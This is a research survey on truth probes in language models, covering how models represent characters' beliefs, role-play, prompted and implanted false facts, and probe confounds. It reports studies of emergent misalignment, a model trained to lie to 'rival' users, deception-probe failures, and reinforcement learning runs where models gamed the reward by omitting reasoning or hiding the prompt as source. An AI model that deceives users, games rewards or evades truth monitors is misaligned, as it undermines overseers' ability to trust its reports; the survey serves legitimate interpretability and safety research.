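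Each of these experiments uses 80 short stories of a single pattern, all of which the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. It suggests that a model stores labels while it reads and works out the answer only after it reaches a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also supports this interpretation, because its probes did not find the full state of a set of boxes at the final token in Llama 3.1 70B. That result relies on decoding alone, and a different probe might have found more.

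For truth probes, this means that the activation at the end of "The cup contains coffee" contains what the model retrieved from the context in response to that statement, which may not include everything the context implies. But Prakash and colleagues studied questions, and a model may handle statements somewhat differently.

### The character's belief and the contents of the jar

Suppose Laura now replaces the beer in Greg's jar with water, and Greg either sees her do it or doesn't. A statement about the jar then has two truth values, one based on the facts of the story and one based on Greg's beliefs.

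| Does Greg see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | True according to Greg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The jar contains water. | yes | yes |
| yes | The jar contains beer. | no | no |
| no | The jar contains water. | yes | no |
| no | The jar contains beer. | no | yes |

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories of this kind to train linear probes for both columns on the outputs of single attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads predicted the facts accurately. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

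Probing for the character's belief is harder than probing for the facts. In the table, the facts depend only on which drink the statement names, so a probe could succeed by detecting the drink that arrived last. Greg's belief also depends on whether he saw the swap. The statement is true for him if it names water and he saw the swap, or if it names beer and he did not. If a model represented the drink and whether Greg saw the swap only as separate directions, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four cases correctly. An accuracy above 75% therefore suggests that the model has already combined them.

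Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. Probes for the facts reached 95% accuracy even in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which fits the suspicion that this task has a shortcut. Probes for the character's belief were about 80% accurate in Llama-2 13B but only about 60% accurate in Pythia 12B. Fine-tuning helped smaller models a great deal but made little difference to Llama-2 70B.

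As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. This shows that the original probes were not simply memorising their training examples. It does not rule out that they relied on shortcuts, because shuffling the labels also makes shortcuts useless.

They also varied the prompt without changing the story's facts. They added ten random tokens, added a belief statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or stated the character's initial belief. They expected the last two changes to help. Even changes that didn't affect the meaning could lower accuracy on the character's belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the representations of the facts as fairly stable and those of other people's beliefs as sensitive to such changes. If the probes for the facts use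 a shortcut, the shortcut may explain part of that stability.

Both teams also changed the models' activations. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral along a direction that marks a statement as true for the character but false in fact. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the character misses the swap, but fell from 95% to 85% on the other stories. The share of stories where it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy on missed swaps from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions correct rose only from 37% to 38%, and steering along a random direction gave 40%. Zhu's direction seems mainly to have made DeepSeek-7B favor the outdated answer. Bortoletto and colleagues improved several models' answers by adding the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect beliefs.

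### One store for beliefs and facts

A probe can find information at a token even if the model does not use it there to tell belief from fact. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows this with texts about colors that have the same form as "Greg believes the jar contains beer. In reality it contains water." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe perfectly distinguished believed colors from real ones using only the activation at the color word, but the model did not rely on that information there to tell them apart.

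However, their interventions suggest that the model stores believed and real values in the same way. They searched for a small set of dimensions at the color word that controls the answer to "What does Anna think?". In three models, changing these dimensions affected answers about reality 87% to 95% as strongly as answers about Anna's belief.

The model chooses between the fact and the belief at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues ran it on a text about a different object and color, copied a few dimensions of the activation at that position, and inserted them into the original run. In every case, the answer switched from the fact to the belief or from the belief to the fact, and the other text's color never appeared. Removing these dimensions from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy from 96% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2% on facts, while removing random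 dimensions had almost no effect.

The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the idea to suppositions, paintings, dreams and the past. Dimensions that controlled the answer in one kind of context also controlled it in the others. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, the transfer was 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the effect of random dimensions and 1 is the effect within the same kind of context. A model may handle "suppose the jar contains water" and "Greg believes the jar contains water" with much the same mechanism, even though a reader should treat the two differently.

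In another experiment in that paper, which bears on the use criterion, models read a rule for sorting objects by color, such as blue ones to Anna and red ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the dimensions that control the reported color always changed the report but never changed the sorting. Other dimensions at the same word controlled the sorting. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the report also changed the sorting 49% of the time. So the representation that determines what a model reports about a premise may not be the one it uses to draw conclusions.

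### Why truth might cluster, and what follows a false premise

The mechanisms described so far carry particular facts. Truth directions may instead arise because models track how truthful a text is in general, as Ravfogel and colleagues proposed. They built a small artificial world to test whether training a model to predict text well is enough to produce such a direction.

Each training text consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, for example "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second attribute better if it checks whether the first one was correct. With a very large number of possible attributes, the check saves this many bits per text:

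H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a truth direction to develop. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe could separate true texts from false ones after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false. This model developed no truth direction when every training text was true.

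The check subtracts the attribute in the text from the one the model recalls for the subject. If they match, little remains, and if they differ, the vector becomes longer. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, so the rest of the vector shrinks after a false statement. For example, if the rest has length 1 and a mismatch adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it, normalising to length 1 leaves the rest unchanged after a true statement but shrinks it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a false one. This weakens the signal for the next answer. It also lets a linear probe distinguish true statements from false ones, because the parts of the vector that all texts share are smaller after false statements.

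The account predicts that a false premise lowers a model's confidence in correct facts generally. If the story about Greg and Laura began with "Paris is in England", the model should become less confident about Churchill's nationality, which has nothing to do with Paris. A conditional belief would change only if the premise were relevant to the hypothesis. The drop in Llama 3 8B's accuracy after false sentences about other people's languages fits the prediction. But general distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because when Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's internal representations of premises towards "false", the hypotheses those premises contradicted became more probable.

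Ravfogel and colleagues also added three times the mass-mean direction to Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 11. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model predicts, at least for the one kind of fact they tested. They do not claim that large models compute this direction as the small model does. In their artificial world, "true" means "most frequent in training", so the experiment cannot separate truth from common opinion.

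### Choosing between the context and prior knowledge

A model can learn what is in Greg's jar only from the story, but when the context says "Paris is in England", it can answer from either the context or its training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model chooses between the two. Each model received a false context, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. An item counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions, which here means "France" when ignoring the context and "England" when relying on it. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 got 85% to 95% of items right.

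The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so Minder and colleagues could copy attention outputs at the last token, just before the model answers, from one run into the other and see which layers switched the answer. In each model, they then found a single direction in one layer that controls whether the model follows the context or its prior knowledge, depending on where the activation is set along it. The direction from the fine-tuned Llama also worked in versions without this fine-tuning, and on prompts that did not state which source to use. Models that were better at the task separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along their direction.

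These interventions are evidence that a model can have both answers available and select one late, so a model that answers "England" may still have "France" available. They do not show what a truth probe would detect, because the knob acts where the model answers, while a truth probe usually takes its input at the end of a statement. A direct test would present "Paris is in England" as context, repeat it as the statement to judge, and turn the knob at the second full stop. If the probe's output changed with the knob, the probe would be tracking which source the model follows. If only the later answer changed, the probe would be tracking something computed before the model selects a source.

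## Does a model represent as true what it says in a role or is told in a prompt?

Role-play is another way to separate the answer that fits a context from the model's own assessment. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, even though it denies this as an ordinary assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether the model's representation of truth changes to match the character's views. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on Qwen3 8B.

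### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

A long prompt can shift a probe's output for every statement, whatever the character believes. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared falsehoods the character would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted the false statement "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." A probe that tracks only the facts should score both kinds alike, while one that tracks the character's views should score the accepted falsehoods higher. A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters. Ten were real people, such as Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were generic figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

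The researchers changed the model's character in five ways:

| Method | What the model received |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of the character's identity, period, style and knowledge |
| Biographical examples | Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name |
| Persona fine-tuning | Training on 300 answers in character |
| Character training | Training on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions in character |
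| Emergent misalignment | Training on bad medical advice, with no historical character |

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to misbehave much more widely. Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions after the medical training, up from 0% before it.

When asked who it was, the model answered in character every time with a system prompt, 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and only about half the time with 32 biographical examples. So if a system prompt barely changes the probe's output, that is not because the model failed to play the role.

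To compare models, the researchers put probe scores on a common scale. If false statements have an average score F and true ones an average score T, a statement with score s gets

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the average score is −2 for falsehoods (F) and 3 for truths (T). A statement that scores −1 is 0.2 of the way from F to T. If training raises its score to 0, it is 0.4 of the way, a lift of 0.2. A lift of 1 would move a statement from F to T. For models with changed weights, Sturgeon and colleagues used refitted probes, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction.

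They also tested how far the model would maintain a false claim. In the challenge test, they wrote the claim into the model's own reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the generalisation test, the user instead asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another language model judged whether the reply defended the claim in the first test and whether it reasoned from the claim in the second.

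### Probe lift and behaviour

The headline results for Llama 3.3 70B are these:

| Training | Probe lift | Defended when challenged | Used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model responded fluently in character but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs at the first objection, often while still in character. It defended true statements from the same period 64.9% of the time, so a general tendency to back down does not fully explain the result.

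The lifts in the table are hard to compare because they measure different things. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the change in the accepted falsehoods from before to after training. The figure for character training is the gap that opened between accepted and rejected falsehoods, measured at layer 30. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and covers only two of 13 categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them, whereas the 56% covers all 13.

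Measurements at layer 30 are doubtful because the probes were trained on plain text. On Llama, a plain-text probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when the statements appeared in chat format, but its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56. With probes refitted at layer 56, the gap was 0.201 for character training and close to zero for persona fine-tuning, which supports the order in the table.

On Qwen3 8B, however, which training method gives the larger gap depends on the probe. Refitted probes gave a gap of 0.089 for character training and 0.047 for persona fine-tuning, while a frozen probe gave 0.050 and 0.089. The evidence for a real shift is stronger on Llama, where a probe that kept the original truth direction, with only its scale recalibrated on the character-trained model, gave a gap of 0.39 at layer 56. Character training also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points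 more often, so the change affected truths as well as falsehoods.

Emergent misalignment raises probe scores whether or not the probes are refitted. For statements denying atrocities, the increase was 0.29 with refitted probes and 0.48 with the frozen one, but the scores still moved less than halfway to the average for true statements.

The emergently misaligned model also often defended false statements about ordinary facts, such as which mountain is the tallest, although the lift for these was only about 0.01. General stubbornness does not fully explain this, because the model defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%). A model can evidently defend a claim that it still represents as false. Conversely, a model fine-tuned on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace had a lift of 0.17 but defended only 3.3% of the claims.

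Within the persona fine-tuned models, the share of claims defended rose with the probe score, from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak (r = 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so Sturgeon and colleagues used a frozen probe to measure its effect. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods widened by 0.86, and for every character. This figure is in the probe's raw units, so it cannot be compared with the calibrated lifts above. On Qwen3 8B, the paper reports a calibrated gap of 0.033, which was positive for nine of the 15 characters.

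The gap opened because accepted falsehoods lost less than other statements, not because they rose. At layer 30 of Llama, the average scores changed as follows:

| Statements | Change with a system prompt |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the character's time | −1.61 |
| False, and rejected by the character | −1.88 |
| False, but accepted by the character | −0.91 |

A fall in every statement's score may only reflect the change of format, so the scores' relative positions matter more. At layer 30, the character's false beliefs moved 0.97 away from other falsehoods and 0.70 closer to the truths, which would be a substantial change if the probe were reliable at that layer. At layer 56, where the probe works better in chat format, the character's false beliefs and other falsehoods still had similar scores.

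The effect was also one-sided. A person from before the 1850s would have doubted that germs cause disease, but the prompt did not lower the scores of such truths significantly more than the scores of truths people accepted at the time. A model that had adopted the character's whole worldview should also lower the scores of the truths the character would doubt.

On Llama, part of the effect occurs even when the facts are not about the character. Giving the model 32 biographical facts about the character widened the gap by 0.88 points at layer 30, while facts about the other characters widened it by 0.67 and encyclopedia facts by about a third of a point. On Qwen, only the character's own biography had a positive effect.

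The model does represent what the character would accept. A separate linear probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. In principle, the character's view and the model's own view could therefore be read from different directions in the activations.

### Why did conversations reverse the probe?

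These shifts are much smaller than the one Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations where a probe came to score false answers about chakras above true ones. Both studies involve a model playing a role, but they differ in almost every other way.

| | Historical characters | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | The end of a statement | The word "Yes" or "No" after a question |
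| Whose turn it is in | The user's | The model's |
| Training data for the probe | Plain true and false sentences | Questions and answers in chat format, some on opposite day |
| Context | A description, a biography or fine-tuning | Several exchanges in which the model takes the disputed position |
| Claims tested | Beliefs common in the character's time | The topic of the conversation |
| Main comparison | Two kinds of falsehood | True and false answers to the same question |
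| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |

Whether the user or the model makes a statement may matter most. When a user tells "Darwin" that the aether carries light, the model only has to understand the remark. When the model's own turn contains "Yes", the character has said it, and the activation may reflect whether that answer suits the character. Von Klinski and colleagues also applied probes to the model's own responses in their persona tests, which many probes failed. Sturgeon and colleagues write that moving the statements to the model's turn changed little, but the appendix they cite for this only compares probes before and after fine-tuning, so the effect of the speaker remains an open question.

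The probes' training could have a similar effect. A probe trained on chat answers may respond to how well an answer suits its context, even if its training data includes opposite-day examples. Plain sentences don't answer a question, so a probe trained on them has less opportunity to learn this.

The claims also differ. In the chakras conversation, the model had already argued for the position in question, and scores on unrelated questions did not change. A system prompt describing Darwin does not mention most of the 120 beliefs, and half of them fall outside his field. These beliefs may be more like the unrelated questions in the conversations than the disputed ones. Models may also hold their views on chakras and consciousness less firmly than their views on physics.

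The choice of comparison cannot account for the whole contrast. The calibrated scores would show if falsehoods had come to score above truths, though a gap between two kinds of falsehood would not by itself. After persona fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods averaged 0.43 and the truths of the period 0.86, so the truths still scored higher.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false facts into the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on questions and answers in chat format and applied it to answers in the model's own turn. For most of the facts, the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This kind of reversal can therefore occur in models other than Gemma and without a long conversation.

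The remaining possible explanations are whose turn the statement appears in, how the probe was trained, and whether the context itself asserts the claim. All three differ between the historical characters and the facts in Slocum and colleagues' prompts, and no experiment has varied one while holding the others fixed. Researchers could start by placing the aether statement in the user's turn and in the model's turn under the same Darwin prompt, and scoring both with a plain-text probe and a chat-trained one. They could then repeat the test after "Darwin" has defended the aether for several exchanges.

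### How deep a prompted fact goes

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know how deeply a model believes a false fact that someone has given it. They judged this by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it under scrutiny, and represents it like facts it already knew. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their challenge and generalisation tests from this work.

The 24 facts ranged from the plausible to the absurd. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, another that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For the prompting condition, a Claude model wrote 20 system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. (They also tried a method that edits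 single facts in the weights, which performed poorly.)

Both prompting and document training made the model use the fact in indirectly related tasks. A model given the cake fact might apply it when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The two methods differed when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model often went back to the true answer, while the document-trained model usually kept the false fact unless it was egregious. For example, one false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022. Under this scrutiny, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model still said it had passed.

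This is good evidence that prompting leaves the original knowledge intact, but weaker evidence that the model treated the prompt unreasonably or superficially. The model was told to set aside its source, and a prompted model still has its earlier knowledge to return to. A reader who had accepted a premise only for the sake of argument should do the same.

In further tests, the effect of the false description also depended on its apparent source. The effect was weakest in a system prompt and strongest when the description was presented as a web search result. This resembles the difference between being told to assume something and reading it in a report, although a search result also comes later in the context, closer to the answer.

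Slocum and colleagues also separated pretence from belief by putting models in situations where acting on a false fact would do real harm. Someone who is only pretending to believe the fact has a reason to stop, because they can see the danger that a believer would miss. The original model, when told to pretend that the fact was true, used it much less often than the document-trained model did, at least for the two intermediate levels of plausibility.

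A standard truth probe scored most prompted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, yet the same model could recover the real facts when asked to. The probe's output therefore did not reliably indicate what the model would say without the prompt. The experiment does not show whether the probe detected a conditional belief or a signal for the answer that the prompt called for.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that would expose the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false on the remaining one. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods from document training: all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the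 five about somewhat earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve an implanted fact just because a probe can distinguish it from known truths. When they broke such a probe down into interpretable components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text was. The hypothetical components suggest that a model may represent an implanted fact somewhat like a supposition. The normality components may only reflect the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages.

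### Training a model to accept any prompted fact

Document training takes a separate run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that accepts whatever fact appears between two markers in its prompt. They trained it on examples in which a marked fact was followed by a document that took the fact as true. The model was trained to predict only the document, and so to write as if the marked fact were true. Some of the marked facts were in fact true, so that the model would not learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood. The training data also included ordinary requests, with no marked fact or an irrelevant one, which the model had to answer as before.

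The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. It covers the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training and 0.65 after training on 100 facts. Each tenfold increase in the number of training facts after that added roughly 0.1, bringing the rate to 0.86 at 10,000 facts.

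The original model's low belief rate is hard to interpret. When the model went along with a marked fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source, and the measure counts this as a failure. But someone who has learned a fact from a document may reasonably cite that document. A rise in the belief rate therefore combines greater acceptance of the fact with less openness about its source.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the marked facts about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the marker. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, Qwen3-8B's belief rate started lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training facts, and reached about 0.6 after 4,000.

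On questions about the consequences of a fact, and on rough estimates that depended on it, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact. It did less well in the push-back test, where it first assessed the marked fact and the user then objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The original model affirmed the fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%, which was still less often than the separately trained models did. On every test, the trained model did worse with facts about events after its knowledge cutoff. Because it had no memory of such events, it tended to credit the prompt.

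### Looking for words of doubt

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the model had accepted the facts or learned to go along with them. Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for signs of doubt in its activations, using a method called the Jacobian lens. A vector in the middle of a model is not yet in the form from which the model chooses its next word, because later layers still have to transform it. The Jacobian of that transformation records how much each number in the final vector would change if one number in the middle vector changed slightly. The lens approximates it with a single matrix J for each layer, fitted on a small set of general texts. It works as follows:

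1. Take the vector h at a middle layer and multiply it by J, to estimate what it contributes to the final vector.
2. Apply the model's own final steps to the result, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens belong to a list of English and Chinese words for falsity and error, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken".
4. Average the count over positions, facts and layers.

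The comparison is clearest at the end of the marked fact, when all the models have processed the same words and none has started its answer. The scale runs from 0 to 10.

| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to accept marked facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

A model trained on documents about one false fact scored 0.006 on that fact and 0.324 on facts that other models had learned. The lens therefore distinguishes an implanted falsehood from one that a model only reads, and by this measure a marked fact resembles an implanted one.

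Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the decline is unlikely to be due to training changing the activations in a way that made the old lens stop working. Training may still have suppressed words of doubt more generally. When the system prompt contained simple false statements without the marker, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Most of the decline therefore occurred even for statements the model had no instruction to accept, though adding the marker removed nearly all of what remained.

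The count also did not predict which facts the trained model would keep asserting when the user pushed back (a rank correlation of 0.03). If it measured depth of belief, it should have been easier to argue the model out of facts that raised more doubt. An absence of words for falsity also doesn't establish belief, since a reader absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking "false".

### When the measure becomes the reward

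Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in its reasoning or reply, and 0 otherwise. Belief rates rose further and matched those of separately trained models on some tests. But the reward measured almost the same thing as the belief rate, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

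Suppose a model that has accepted a fact leaves the prompt unmentioned in 90% of its answers, while a model that is only complying does so in 10%. The accepting model is then nine times as likely to give an answer that doesn't mention the prompt, so such an answer is good evidence of acceptance. If the reward trains the complying model to leave the prompt unmentioned 90% of the time too, both models are equally likely to give such an answer, and it no longer helps tell them apart.

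Earlier attempts show that this kind of training can easily reward behavior that defeats its purpose. One reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that followed the fact reached 95%, but on direct questions between 78% and 93% of those answers cited the prompt. In another run, the model achieved a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, which left no room to mention the source.

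Measures that the reward did not target are more informative. The share of conversations in which the model held on to the fact rose from 47% to 55% under push-back, but it fell slightly on questions that presupposed the real facts. The falsity count was now somewhat related to persistence: the model held on less often to facts that raised more doubt (a rank correlation of −0.37). These results don't suggest that reinforcement learning made the beliefs much deeper, although the belief rate alone would give that impression.

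The lens and the truth probe also seem to disagree about facts in an ordinary prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, adding a system prompt to an otherwise unchanged model made a truth probe score most false answers as true. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the lens clearly showed words for falsity in the unchanged model, both at the end of the prompt and while the model processed an answer from the trained model that assumed the false fact. The studies used different models, so the results do not contradict each other. One model could also contain separate signals for which answer follows from the prompt and whether the prompt is right. Applying both methods to the same token of the same answer would test this directly.

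## What does a probe learn if truth always matches another property in training?

A model may represent both whether a statement is true and which answer the context calls for. If the two agree on every training example, a probe can fit the labels perfectly by detecting either one, and its score on similar examples won't show which it has learned. Any confound, meaning a property correlated with truth in the training data, creates the same ambiguity. To resolve it, researchers need examples where truth and the confound disagree.

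### Truth with and without "not"

Probes trained on affirmative statements often did worse than chance on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure using activations from Llama 3 8B. They took the activations at the full stops of statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, with and without "not". They approximate each activation as

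activation = topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, true statements lie ahead of false ones when they are affirmative and behind them when they are negated.

The product τ·p is 1 whenever the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. For "Paris is not in France", τ and p are both −1, so the product is 1, and "Paris is in France" is true. Affirmative statements have no "not" to remove, so τ·p always equals τ.

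Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2), and the topic average is zero. The last two columns give the scores of mass-mean probes.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Tokyo is in Poland. | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Tokyo is not in Poland. | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
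| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), a mixture of t_G and t_P. It separates its training data perfectly but misclassifies both negated statements. If the probe is trained on all four statements, the contributions of t_P cancel and the direction is (2, 0). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the same arithmetic to find both directions. The affirmative and negated statements give differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4). Adding these gives a multiple of t_G, and subtracting them gives a multiple of t_P.

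Real activations behaved much like this. Bürger and colleagues learned both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. t_G separated true from false statements well, with or without "not". Along t_P, accuracy was high on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) later found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2: one for truth, one for the truth of the claim without "not", and one for whether the sentence is negated.

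Adding negated statements removes this confound but not others. After removing both directions from the activations, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true and false statements about cities, but the direction that separated them did not transfer to other topics. Some features therefore correlate with truth only within a topic, which is why they gave every topic equal weight in training.

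Bürger and colleagues also tested a classifier built on t_G on lies that Llama told in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites. They reported about 95% accuracy in the first version of the paper and 93.8% in a later conference presentation. These results are encouraging, but the test included only 104 clear-cut replies.

### A secret for allies and rivals

Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies a confound closer to role-play. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

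| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |

In the main version, the model replies with one of two letters, and the prompt randomly assigns the letters to 0 and 1 on each trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the letter. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the prompt.

On ally trials, the secret bit and the expected answer are the same, so training a probe for one is training a probe for the other. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, and this fixes the relation between the probe's AUROCs:

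1. Training on ally trials with either label gives the same probe, and so the same scores on rival trials.
2. The AUROC for the secret bit is the share of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores above a trial with bit 0.
3. The AUROC for the expected answer uses the same pairs, but now the trial with bit 0 should score higher, because its expected answer is 1.
4. Every pair that counts as correct for one label counts as wrong for the other, and a tie counts as half for both. The two AUROCs therefore add up to 1.

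For example, suppose a probe scores two rival trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 at 0.4 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the secret bit and 0.75 for the expected answer.

On rival trials, the probe that has an AUROC near 0 for truth has an AUROC near 1 for the expected answer. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost or hidden the truth. Taufeeque et al. and Natarajan et al. had reported deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37. Jayabahu warns against treating such scores as evidence of lost information, but doesn't claim that this confound caused them.

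### Training on both kinds of trial

The main model was Gemma 2 9B, trained with reinforcement learning to play the game. It lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, over three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

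In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the directions of the two kinds of probe was between 0.53 and 0.59, so they partly agree. The second kind is therefore not the first with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would do well on rival trials and fail on ally trials. However, Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials, which would have shown directly that one probe works for both kinds of user.

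The simple model that could explain the rotation Yang and colleagues measured, with the truth in one coordinate and the model's answer in the other, also fits the failure of the ally-trained probes. Ally trials are at (1, a) for bit 1 and (−1, −a) for bit 0, where a is the strength of the answer signal, so a mass-mean probe has a direction proportional to (1, a). A rival trial with bit 1 is at (1, −a), and its score is proportional to

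1·1 + a·(−a) = 1 − a²

The probe ranks rival trials correctly when a is below 1 and in reverse order when a is above 1. If the answer signal grows from layer to layer, the probe should work in the middle layers and fail near the final layer. This happened in the experiments, where ally-trained probes that reversed at the final layer had reached an AUROC of 1 at an earlier layer.

The simple model may also explain why ally-trained probes did not reverse in two language models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B and one of Mistral 7B, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Both answered allies truthfully but gave every rival the same answer. If the second coordinate follows the language model's actual answer, it is constant on these rival trials and can't affect the ranking. These exceptions suggest that the reversed probes follow the language model's own answer more than the answer the game calls for, but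 Jayabahu did not test the two against each other.

The comparison between the two forms of training is not entirely fair, because probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the others had about 350. The experiment shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training on both kinds of trial also requires rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have.

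### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the direction it learned in one condition, while a refitted probe learns a new direction in each condition. If truth and the expected answer coincide in the training data, refitting can change which of them the probe detects.

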